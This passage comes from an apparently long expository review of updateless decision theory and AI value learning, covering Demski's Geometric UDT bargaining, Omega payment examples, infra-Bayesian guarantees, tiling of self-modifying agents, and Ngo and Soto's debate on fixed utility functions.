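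When every hypothesis gains something, each hypothesis's fair weight is proportional to its exponent divided by its gain. The gains here are 81 and 18, so the weights are in the ratio 0.9/81 to 0.1/18, or 2 to 1. The fair prior for this policy therefore gives rainbows about 67% instead of 90%.

By that prior, devoting all of rainbow-world to rainbows contributes 60 × 2/3 = 40 to expected utility, and devoting it to puppies contributes 120 × 1/3 = 40. The agent is indifferent between them, so the fair prior alone does not determine a share of 35%. The problem is worse in the example with nothing to trade. The only prior that makes the learning policy optimal there gives rainbows 9/19, or about 47%, and by that prior all four policies are equally good. An agent running ordinary UDT with this prior might make rainbows everywhere. Demski's claim is correct, but the bargain must be solved first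 to find the fair prior, and an agent given only that prior may not choose the policy that was agreed.

*Rational Bargaining* raises a general objection to Nash's solution, using the case of an arbitrator who has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's solution prescribes a coin flip, but the paper argues that a rational decision maker would randomise only between options that seem equally good. If rainbow-world's output were indivisible, the 35% share would have to be a lottery too. The lottery's two outcomes are equally good under the fair prior, so it meets this requirement. But an indifferent agent could simply pick either outcome, whereas the product of gains is higher for the lottery than for either outcome alone.

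### Five visits from Omega

Bargaining was originally meant to limit how much an updateless agent gives up for worlds that turned out not to exist. In an example from Demski's 2024 essay, the agent starts with $500 and Omega visits five times at the usual stakes, basing every visit on the same coin toss. The bargain is between the two outcomes of the toss.

Demski's calculation sets the disagreement point at $0 in each world, so the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. The last column instead uses the disagreement point he adopted the following year, the updateful policy, under which the agent refuses every time and keeps its $500 in either world.

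| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product with a fallback of $0 | Product with the updateful fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | −1,000,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | −4,000,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | −9,000,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | −16,000,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | −25,000,000 |

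With a fallback of $0, the agent pays twice and then stops, whereas ordinary UDT would pay all five times. The size of the payments matters, not the number of visits. By the same arithmetic, the agent would refuse if Omega asked once for the whole $500 in return for $50,000.

With the updateful fallback, the agent never pays. Each payment is a gain after heads and a loss after tails, and no number of payments can make both sides better off. Demski described this problem in 2024, writing that the world where the agent pays "simply loses out" and that the other world has nothing to offer it. A fallback of $0 avoids the problem by assuming that, without an agreement, both worlds would lose money they already have. There seems to be no independent reason for this assumption, and the answer depends on it. With a fallback of $300 for each world, the agent would pay once.

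Demski speculates that the agent might agree to pay sometimes as part of a larger bargain. This can work if each world gains from payments made in the other. Suppose Omega also asks for $100 after heads and rewards the agent after tails. The agent then gives up $100 and receives $10,000 in each world, so the product is positive and the agent pays in both.

### Lizard World as a party to the bargain

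Demski also hoped in 2024 that bargaining would justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having updateful policies. He suggested that such worlds are greedy and that a fair prior shouldn't concede much to them. The updateful fallback makes ignoring them harder to justify through bargaining.

We can treat Earth and Lizard World as two hypotheses, with Omega's coin toss inside the Earth hypothesis. Under the disagreement policy, the agent refuses Omega, so it gets nothing from him on Earth and receives the reward R in Lizard World. Paying would gain $4,950 on Earth but lose R in Lizard World. This fails the test that neither hypothesis should lose, so the agent refuses to pay on Earth.

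Neither the size of R nor the prior probability of Lizard World affects this result. Under ordinary UDT, very improbable lizards had to offer billions of dollars to get the same effect, but here one dollar would be enough. A bargain with an updateful fallback ensures that people on Earth do no worse than they would with an updateful machine, but it lets an improbable hypothesis prevent them from doing better.

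One way out is to make the disagreement policy less updateful, so that the agent in the fallback learns which hypothesis is true but remains updateless about everything else. It would then pay Omega on Earth, because the coin toss belongs to the Earth hypothesis, and the fallback would not include the lizards' reward. A policy of refusing would cost Earth $4,950, so the test now excludes that policy instead, and the agent pays. This repair works only if Earth and Lizard World are in separate hypotheses. If one large hypothesis contained both, the agent would average over them as ordinary UDT does, and the lizards would have as much influence as before.

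Threats can also be a danger. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses bargains in which each player picks a fallback strategy and the two strategies together determine the disagreement point, which can reward players for making threats. In Geometric UDT, the designer sets the fallback and the hypotheses don't choose strategies, so this problem doesn't arise. Demski says he picked Nash's solution mostly out of habit. Diffractor also considers other solutions, including Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Changing the solution would not help people on Earth against the lizards, though, as long as every party can insist on its fallback.

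### Negative gains and small gains

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. This causes a problem even in the simplest puppies-and-rainbows example, where neither hypothesis is nosy. The disagreement policy makes puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world, so its gains are zero and their product is zero. Swapping them gives gains of −100 and −90, whose product is 9,000. Taken literally, maximizing the product therefore means giving everyone in both worlds the opposite of what they want.

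As the commenter said, it is easy to rule this out by assumption. Nash's solution normally excludes outcomes that leave any party below its fallback, and restoring that condition is enough. The version with exponents needs this condition anyway, because a negative number raised to a fractional power is generally not a real number.

The same commenter worried that exponents give too much weight to improbable hypotheses when values are less than 1. This objection seems mistaken about positive gains, because a factor's influence on the choice depends on how much it changes in proportion from one policy to another, not on its size. With a gain of 0.01, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.9 contributes a factor of about 0.016, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes about 0.63. But whether gains are large or small, halving the gain of the first hypothesis cuts the product by 46%, while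 halving the gain of the second cuts it by 7%. Multiplying all the gains by 1,000 would increase every policy's product by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Gains of exactly zero do cause trouble, however.

### Hypotheses that cannot gain

Demski acknowledges that Geometric UDT does badly when one utility function is the negative of another. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so a policy can at best leave both unchanged. Their gains are then zero, which makes the whole product zero, however much the policy helps the other hypotheses. The agent therefore becomes indifferent between a policy that helps those hypotheses and the disagreement policy. If the machine in the 60-and-120 example also had one hypothesis on which statues are good and another on which they are equally bad, the exchange of goods would lose its advantage.

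Opposed pairs of value hypotheses are likely to be common. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no observation of behaviour can rule out the exact opposite of the true goal. Every action that is better by one is worse by the other, even if neither is nosy. Demski expects machine learning to often produce the extreme case, in which every utility function has an exact negative and no Pareto improvements exist. A neural network that can represent a function can usually represent its negative by changing the signs in its last layer.

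The formula also fails without opposed hypotheses, because every product is zero if even one hypothesis cannot gain from a bargain. A non-nosy hypothesis with conclusive evidence in its own world cannot gain, since it already gets its best possible result from an updateful agent. Such hypotheses cause no difficulty for ordinary UDT.

One commenter asked whether this meant that ignoring the opposed pair would be a Pareto improvement. A partial repair based on this question is to leave every hypothesis that cannot gain out of the product, but keep the rule that no hypothesis may lose. The exchange of goods then wins again, as long as it doesn't change the number of statues. If it did, one of the statue hypotheses would lose and the rule would exclude the exchange.

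When every hypothesis has its negative, the same rule excludes almost every other policy, and the agent stays with the disagreement policy. This failure is fairly mild because the agent still learns values as well as an updateful agent would, but the bargain adds nothing and the agent loses all the advantages of being updateless.

### Winning coalitions

For the extreme case, Demski suggests instead that a policy might have to be Pareto optimal only for a *winning coalition*, a set of hypotheses that designers choose so that it includes human values with very high probability. Hypotheses outside the coalition don't affect whether a policy meets this standard. For example, if a reversed goal starts with odds of 1 to 32, a coalition could exclude it and still hold the other 97% of the prior probability, and the agent would be free to improve on the disagreement policy.

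Demski's post gives this suggestion only two sentences and doesn't say how to choose the coalition. Probability alone can't settle the choice if the reversed goal is as probable as the true one. Leaving a hypothesis out also removes its guarantee, so the agent may disregard it even when the evidence for it is overwhelming. For example, a 99% coalition could omit the puppy hypothesis, which began at 1% and became the most probable after three observations.

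Designers could let the agent choose the coalition after it has seen the evidence. But that is a form of updating, and an agent that expected to update this way might have a motive to commit itself beforehand.

### How finely to divide the prior

All these results depend on how the designer divides the possibilities into hypotheses, though the exponents remove part of this dependence. Suppose the designer splits the rainbow hypothesis in the 60-and-120 example into ten variants that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Without exponents, its gain appears in the product ten times instead of once, and rainbow-world devotes about 36% of its output to rainbows instead of none. With exponents, each variant has a tenth of the original probability, so the ten factors multiply to the original single factor.

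Exponents don't help when a division between hypotheses separates outcomes that the agent would otherwise average. In the five-visit mugging, an agent whose fallback is updateful never pays if it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers both, the agent maximises expected wealth and pays all five times. Every hypothesis has its own guaranteed minimum, so dividing one hypothesis into two adds a constraint.

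Demski returned to this question in a 2026 essay, *coherent care*, where the division of the prior represents *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what we might care about. If the prior has only one part, containing every possible world, the agent has no moral uncertainty and is fully updateless, as in ordinary UDT. An agent may also be morally uncertain about how Omega's coin landed, because it wants utility in the real world and not in some other one. The theory allows such an agent to refuse to pay. On this view, an agent is fully updateful if it treats every fact as a moral fact.

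The essay bases this on an account of what makes something a single agent. The parts of an agent, like the organs of an animal, mostly serve shared purposes, so good advice to an agent should not set its decisions against each other. One way to make this precise is to say that an agent's decisions conflict if there is a Pareto improvement by the preferences it has at each decision point. An updateful machine in the 60-and-120 example fails this test, since after learning what people value it would, in either world, prefer that both worlds had exchanged goods. According to Demski, decisions can share a purpose even if the agent has different beliefs when it makes them, as long as it is uncertain about the same thing each time.

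The 60-and-120 example is also a problem for his description of the updateful extreme. It has just two worlds, each with its own hypothesis, which is the finest possible division, but Pareto optimality still requires the agent to depart from the updateful policy. Even if every fact counted as a moral fact, the agent would be fully updateful only if its values and beliefs also stopped linking one world to another. Demski says he hasn't completely worked out the picture and is unsure of the details.

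The picture also currently protects people less than the 2025 proposal. It requires Pareto optimality, but it doesn't specify a disagreement policy or a way to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies. In the nosy puppies-and-rainbows example, making rainbows everywhere is Pareto optimal too, because any change that produced more puppies would leave fewer rainbows. An agent could therefore meet the requirement while ignoring everything puppy-lovers told it.

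## Where the views part, and what would settle each point

### Maximising expected utility or securing a guarantee

Geometric UDT gives up some expected utility, measured by the agent's own prior, so that no value hypothesis does worse than it would under an updateful machine. In the comments on the proposal, Demski and one reader disagreed about whether a designer should want that. (Calculations in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

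The reader accepted the nosy version of the puppies and rainbows example as stated. If both hypotheses give equal weight to both worlds, the machine gains nothing by finding out which world is real, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The reader suspected that this looks wrong only because we imagine people with more structure than the example gives them. On this view, real people want to follow a good process that they trust to tell puppies from rainbows, rather than holding a 50% probability about some ideal "right thing", and a properly built AI would follow that process too.

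Demski agreed that the machine should make rainbows if the even odds are the best description of what people prefer. But he said the odds might instead express people's uncertainty about values they already have but cannot yet state well enough to build into a machine. In that case the best outcome is whatever satisfies the true values, and he thinks Geometric UDT comes close to it if value learning works well. The reader asked whether assuming that both hypotheses are nosy removes this distinction, since the average still favours rainbows.

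Demski then compared his argument to frequentist statistics, which assumes that there is a true frequency and looks for methods that work whatever that frequency is. Suppose a Bayesian is as confident that a coin is fair as if she had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. After nine heads in ten new tosses, she puts the chance of heads at 59/110, or about 54%. A frequentist might report the share of heads in the new tosses, 90%. The Bayesian's method does better on average if nearly all coins are fair. But her estimate is far off if this coin really lands heads nine times in ten, whereas the share of heads is right on average for any coin. Demski likewise postulates true values and looks for a policy with a guarantee for them. He wrote that people know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, "whatever they are".

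That claim holds only against an updateful machine, and even then "at least as good" would be more accurate. It is false against a machine that makes rainbows everywhere, because people who value rainbows would get 200 from that machine and only 100 from one that matches the product to the world. So Demski is offering a guaranteed minimum, and the expected utility given up for it depends on the prior. At even odds, matching gives up 5 units out of 100. If designers are 99% sure that people value rainbows, making rainbows everywhere is worth 198 and matching is worth 99.9, so they would give up about half the expected utility to protect against a 1% chance of getting nothing.

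Another of Demski's replies makes his position harder to defend. Asked whether the correct prior depends on one's values, he said that in UDT probabilities feel more like a measure of how much the agent cares about each possibility. But if 50% is a degree of caring, there is no unknown truth for a guarantee to protect, so Demski needs at least some of the prior to express ignorance. In an earlier draft that he left below his final answer, he seemed to accept the reader's point, writing that the case for tying an AI's values to ours relies on our values not being nosy.

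He also mentioned a different justification, *Knightian uncertainty*, though he said it was not the one he had in mind. This is uncertainty that a person declines to express as a single probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision, represents it with a set of probability distributions. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least that value. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, explains that averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because the average is just another single prior.

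Applied to nosy puppies and rainbows, this rule stops the machine from making only rainbows, provided that the set includes a prior of 9/19 (about 47%) for rainbows, at which the two goods are equally valuable. A set running from 45% to 55% is enough. The best policy then devotes 47% of total output across the two worlds to rainbows and 53% to puppies, which is worth about 94.7 under either hypothesis. The machine can achieve this by making the same mixture in both worlds without looking at anyone, so Knightian uncertainty guarantees a minimum value but gives the machine no reason to learn. The rule also depends on scale. If the puppy hypothesis used 900 instead of 90, and the set included every prior, the machine would make 90% rainbows, because a few puppies would be enough to raise the puppy score.

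Asking people what they would accept could help settle the disagreement. Suppose the machine tells people in puppy-world that it will make rainbows, because people who valued rainbows would have wanted them there too. If the puppy-lovers understood the reasoning and still considered it a fair application of their own views, the even odds were a preference and the reader is right. I expect most would object. That would show that something is wrong with making rainbows everywhere, but not that Demski's repair is the right one. If people want whatever a good process identifies, designers could instead replace both hypotheses with non-nosy ones, and ordinary UDT would then learn.

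### Learning while keeping the gains of never updating

In August 2024, Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* proposed a compromise between updating and not updating. Martín Soto replied that no fully general compromise exists. An agent that doesn't update is stuck with its prior forever, while one that does is vulnerable to traps, situations in which other agents exploit its response to information. For instance, Alice's willingness to swerve gives the predictor a reason to dare. Demski had suggested updating only on which beliefs we endorse, but Soto sees no reason why that update would be safer than others. A predictor could reward agents for ignoring what they learn about their own prior as easily as for ignoring a coin toss.

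Demski was comfortable assuming that such cases don't arise to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory also handled them "somewhat sanely". He suggested that an agent could accept Omega's repeated offer finitely many times, or some fraction of the time, to get part of the gain without sacrificing too much in any one world. Soto answered that someone with five cakes can eat some and keep the others, but can't do both with any one cake. Demski thought the two views were compatible, and added that you can also slice a cake, meaning that the agent can choose at random.

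The numbers support both Soto and Demski. When Omega returns every week on the basis of the same coin toss, and later payments are discounted by 1% a week, an agent that always pays loses $10,000 in total after tails and gains $1 million after heads. An agent that pays in half the weeks loses $5,000 or gains $500,000. The compromise lets the agent choose a point between the extremes but, as Soto said, doesn't soften the trade-off, because each dollar saved after tails still costs $100 after heads. If every dollar is worth the same to an updateless agent, it has no reason to choose a point in the middle, so Demski needs something like bargaining to provide a reason.

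If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the conflict nearly disappears. An agent that pays every time for 100 weeks ends up behind only if all 100 coins land tails, because a single head brings in $10,000 and the other 99 weeks cost $9,900. In almost every possible world, including the actual one, paying leaves the agent better off. An agent that learns from experience could discover this, so Demski's partial compromises are most convincing where situations repeat independently. Soto's objection applies to single, irreversible choices, such as an AI's decision about what to fill the universe with.

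Soto had a related exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who helped originate functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. Yudkowsky denied that an updateless agent must avoid information, since its policy can respond to whatever it learns. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide how much its later actions should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets it respond better in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. The best amount depends on the agent's beliefs, so updateless agents with different priors may commit to incompatible policies. According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems will very probably avoid this, but Soto had seen no convincing argument that they will.

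Another commenter thought that an updateless agent could simply adopt updateful policies whenever they are best. Soto doubted the prior used to judge those policies, because it has to be fixed at some point, probably long before it contains enough information to justify a permanent commitment.

Soto's claim is easy to prove in its most general form, because for any policy one can describe an environment that punishes exactly that policy. It is harder to determine whether some realistic class of environments excludes enough of these for an agent to learn and still benefit from being updateless. A proof that some broad prior lets UDT learn to pay when the coins are new, and eventually stop serving Lizard World, would support Demski's view. Soto would rather study particular cases: which ways of getting information from people are safe, which actions are likely to set off traps, and which features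 of our physical surroundings hint at safe moves. Demski answered that theory built on unrealistic assumptions often still holds when researchers relax them, as most of Newton's predictions survived general relativity.

### Keeping the prior for physics and learning about logic

A commenter on Demski's essay, apparently Vanessa Kosoy, agrees that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, but proposes that the agent should keep its prior about physics (how the world happens to be) and learn about logic (what computations return). The commenter says that a *no-regret* criterion in a framework called Formal Computational Realism makes this idea precise. Regret is how much less an agent earned than the best policy would have, and a no-regret agent's average regret shrinks towards zero over time.

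Filan's interview with Kosoy describes how an agent might learn about logic. In what Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, an infra-Bayesian agent also has a computer on which it can run programs, and it treats their results as observations, much like what it sees in the world. One reason to handle logic differently may be that mistakes about it usually do little harm. An agent that wrongly guesses what a program will return can run the program and improve its method of guessing, but it may not get a second chance after a wrong guess about people.

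Some people do see the two kinds of fact differently. One of Demski's readers would pay Omega whenever the offer depends on a single coin toss, but leaned towards never paying when it depends on a digit of π. In a separate thread, a commenter compares the millionth digit of π with the fact that there are infinitely many primes. An agent could be wrong about the digit and still think much as before, but it could hardly deny that there are infinitely many primes without losing much of its ability to do mathematics. It is therefore unclear what Omega would simulate to work out what the agent would have done if there were only finitely many primes.

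The table applies a simple reading of the split to cases from earlier sections.

| What the agent is unsure about | Physics or logic | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| How Omega's coin landed | Physics | It keeps paying |
| A digit of π | Logic | It stops paying once it learns the digit |
| Whether it is on Earth or in Lizard World | Physics | The lizards keep their influence |
| What people value, when it must observe them to find out | Physics | Nosy hypotheses keep their influence |
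| What people value, when it has all the data but must work out what they imply | Logic | It can discard the wrong hypotheses |

On this reading, the proposal helps in only one of the two value-learning cases. The machine in the puppies-and-rainbows example learns by observing people for three seconds, so it would still make rainbows everywhere. The division between the two cases may also be unstable. If a description of someone's brain and a long calculation together determine what that person values, the question of what they value changes from one about physics to one about logic once the agent finishes collecting data.

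The comment also conjectures that the no-regret condition implies something like Demski's Eventual Learning, but defers the proof. Eventual Learning covers coin tosses too, however, and an agent that never gives up its prior about physics would violate it. So either the theorem would have to concern a weaker version of Eventual Learning, or the agent would have to be more willing to revise its prior about physics than the slogan suggests.

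If an agent keeps its physical prior for good, much depends on that prior, and Kosoy's work offers something more definite on it. In the interview, she describes an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel. An agent that describes the world in terms of its own observations may find it quite plausible that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black, because "all pixels black" is a short description. A physicist would dismiss the idea because the laws of physics don't refer to that camera. Infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore has the agent describe the world from a bird's-eye view and then look for places where its own source code is running. Kosoy says the gain is similar to having a better prior. This approach would make some strange worlds less probable, but perhaps not those whose inhabitants reward behaviour everywhere, because describing such worlds doesn't require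 any special reference to the agent's own camera.

### Would an updateless agent keep its own design?

The argument that updateful agents would rewrite themselves is weaker if updateless agents would too. In 2024, Demski had no *tiling theorem* for UDT, which would prove that a UDT agent free to alter itself or build a successor chooses the same design again, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* has since sketched some results of this kind, but a reader of Demski's 2024 essay had already argued that UDT keeps its design only under a strong assumption.

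The reader's argument concerns an updateless agent that follows evidential decision theory. Because the agent's decision today and its later decision are different events, the later one may be correlated with facts that today's decision is not correlated with. By the agent's current standards, letting its later self act on those correlations would be a mistake.

Suppose a machine will one day decide whether to help a distant superintelligence, which faces the same choice. Helping would lower the machine's utility by 1, and being helped would raise it by 3. The two reason so similarly that each expects the other to make the same choice 90% of the time. When the time comes, helping has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 and refusing has 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the machine would help. But suppose a much simpler early version of the machine decides today whether to bind its later self, and the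 distant system's behaviour is not correlated with this decision. If q is the probability that the distant system helps, binding the later self to help has an expected utility of 3q − 1 and binding it to refuse has 3q. The early version therefore binds its later self to refuse, whatever q is, and the later self no longer decides as an updateless evidential agent would.

Demski had not yet studied the argument in detail, but answered that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so it is more useful to ask *when* a design tiles. He said one could exclude the counterexample by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that makes the agent take that action. He admitted this was a big assumption, but it was the kind he had expected to need. He cited Yudkowsky's view that such theorems must assume an environment that responds only to an agent's policy,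 not to the "rituals of cognition" that produce it.

Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable for any decision theory, because no design could survive in every environment that rewards agents for having a different one. For example, a being might pay $1 million to every agent whose code contains an instruction to update, whatever the agent does. A UDT agent could add the instruction, make sure it changes nothing else, and collect the money.

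But the reader's counterexample needs only a difference between what an early decision and a late one indicate, not anyone who cares how the machine thinks. That difference looks realistic. The reader imagines a person deciding whether to program an early AI to take some action. A thousand years later, the superintelligence that this AI has become faces the same choice with a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's decision would presumably correlate mostly with those of other people and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. The reader agreed that Demski's assumption would defeat the counterexample, but would not rely on that assumption in practice.

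Demski treats the assumption as part of a sanity check. He would first prove that UDT keeps its design in easy cases, then find out whether it at least chooses its successors reasonably in harder ones. He also thinks it is quite plausible that UDT needs generalising.

How much this harms value learning depends on what the successor gives up. The machine that binds itself to refuse help can still make puppies for people who want puppies, because the change affects its dealings with a distant system and leaves its response to evidence about people intact. Designers would want a narrower theorem than the one under discussion, showing that a successor keeps the parts of the policy that respond to people's values, whatever else it changes. Whether Demski's assumption holds is partly an empirical question, because it depends on how similarly an early system and its far more capable successor make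 decisions.

### Can a fixed, unknown utility function represent people's values?

All the proposals so far represent people's values as a fixed but unknown utility function, or as several that bargain. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questions this approach using UDT2, a version of UDT. A UDT2 agent with knowledge Y and utility function U imagines returning to an earlier state of knowledge X. It briefly searches for the policy that would have been best for U given its expectations at X, then applies that policy to Y. Ngo finds it suspicious that the earlier self knows much less but has exactly the same utility function. He asks how the agent could know what it cares about if it goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is.

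If the earlier self doesn't know U, it has to plan for all the utility functions it might come to have, which means adding them up, and there is no standard way to do that. Ngo considered letting the earlier self also choose a value-learning algorithm V, which turns later knowledge into a utility function, so that it scores as highly as possible on the utility function V produces. He withdrew this idea in an edit. One problem is that the best choice would be a V that always returns an easily satisfied goal, for the same reason that the child in the parents example asks whichever parent will say "banker". Ngo concluded that the agent must start with some preferences, including preferences about how its values should change, and use those to choose V.

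Soto described a way to keep the standard model, mainly to criticise it. The agent would want to maximise a variable U, and would care about dogs or apples only because they may turn out to produce U. It might later learn that dogs produce a lot of it. Soto argued that real agents don't deliberate like that, and that the choices of an agent that did would be dominated by worlds in which it cares a great deal about things that are easy to produce.

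Ngo was less worried, and gave an example of a trade. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in world P it is the other way round. A paperclip-maximiser is in L. A lollipop-maximiser tells it, "Before I knew which world we were in, I committed to giving paperclip-maximisers all my resources in P, provided that they would give me all of theirs in L." Under UDT, the paperclip-maximiser should hand over its resources. Ngo considers this essentially the same as giving way to worlds in which one cares about easy things, and he thinks it is fine.

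A simple example makes the trade look attractive. Suppose each agent can make either ten of the easy item or one of the hard item, and the two worlds are equally likely. Without the trade, the paperclip-maximiser expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 paperclips. With it, the paperclip-maximiser expects 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the lollipop-maximiser gains just as much.

The comparison with uncertain values is weaker than Ngo suggests, however. Both agents in his example know what they want, both exist in both worlds, and each gains by its own standards, so nobody has to decide how many lollipops a paperclip is worth. An agent unsure of its values has to make that decision. It also has no second agent to trade with, since one of its two value hypotheses is false. If the hypotheses are non-nosy and the agent can find out which is true before it acts, it serves the true one, no matter how easy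 the other would have been to satisfy.

Soto's worry applies when the agent has to act before it finds out which goal is correct. If one candidate goal is a thousand times easier to satisfy than its only rival, and the utility functions count each item equally, the agent will pursue the easier goal whenever that goal's probability is above about one in a thousand. Ngo replied that he wasn't recommending accepting every such deal. He wrote that it would be nuts to give everything to a pain-maximiser just because pain is easier to create than pleasure. Soto answered that anything that purely maximises expected value will take every deal its beliefs favour. Refusing to hold the beliefs that lead to bad deals only moves the problem from decision theory to the theory of belief.

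Soto and Ngo disagreed most directly about V. Soto suggested treating U as a number that the agent sees in the corner of its eye, so that UDT needs no change. Ngo objected that nobody observes utility, and that something has to derive it from experience. Soto accepted this, but said that once the designers have fixed V, its outputs are just more observations, so V adds nothing new. He therefore thinks the model suits only values that have already become rigid, and leaves out how an agent slowly builds up its values while its concepts and way of planning also change. Even if V were "run a copy of me thinking about ethics", all the interesting events would be hidden inside V.

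The simpler model still has a practical advantage. Armstrong states that designers can fully solve the problem of an agent manipulating its own value learning if the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, but warns that this requirement may be too restrictive. Designers who replace the distribution with something more lifelike may lose that solution. Another commenter in Ngo's thread defended the original approach by arguing that UDT was meant to preserve an agent's preferences while its knowledge changed. On this view, a fixed utility function was a deliberate simplification, and an agent that doesn't know its own preferences presents an additional problem. The commenter also thought it more practical to decide from only slightly less knowledge than one has, and to make policies for the medium term instead of for all time.

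A later comment in the thread, probably Ngo's, describes commitment differently. An agent might consist of many parts that vote on what to do, and it makes a commitment when it stops updating one part but lets that part keep its vote. People may work somewhat like this. A strong fear of death or a rule absorbed in childhood can keep influencing someone who has since learned better, and the comment suggests that such stubbornness may have had evolutionary benefits. If this picture is accurate, a person's values include old commitments that the person might or might not want to keep, and no single utility function describes those values until someone decides which votes should count.

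Researchers could test part of this disagreement by presenting the same people, or the same AI systems, with the same moral arguments in different orders and checking whether their views converge. If they mostly do, a fixed unknown utility function is a reasonable approximation, and V is a method for estimating it. If their views end up far apart, there is no single answer for V to estimate, and a designer who chooses V is choosing among the views its subjects could have come to hold.
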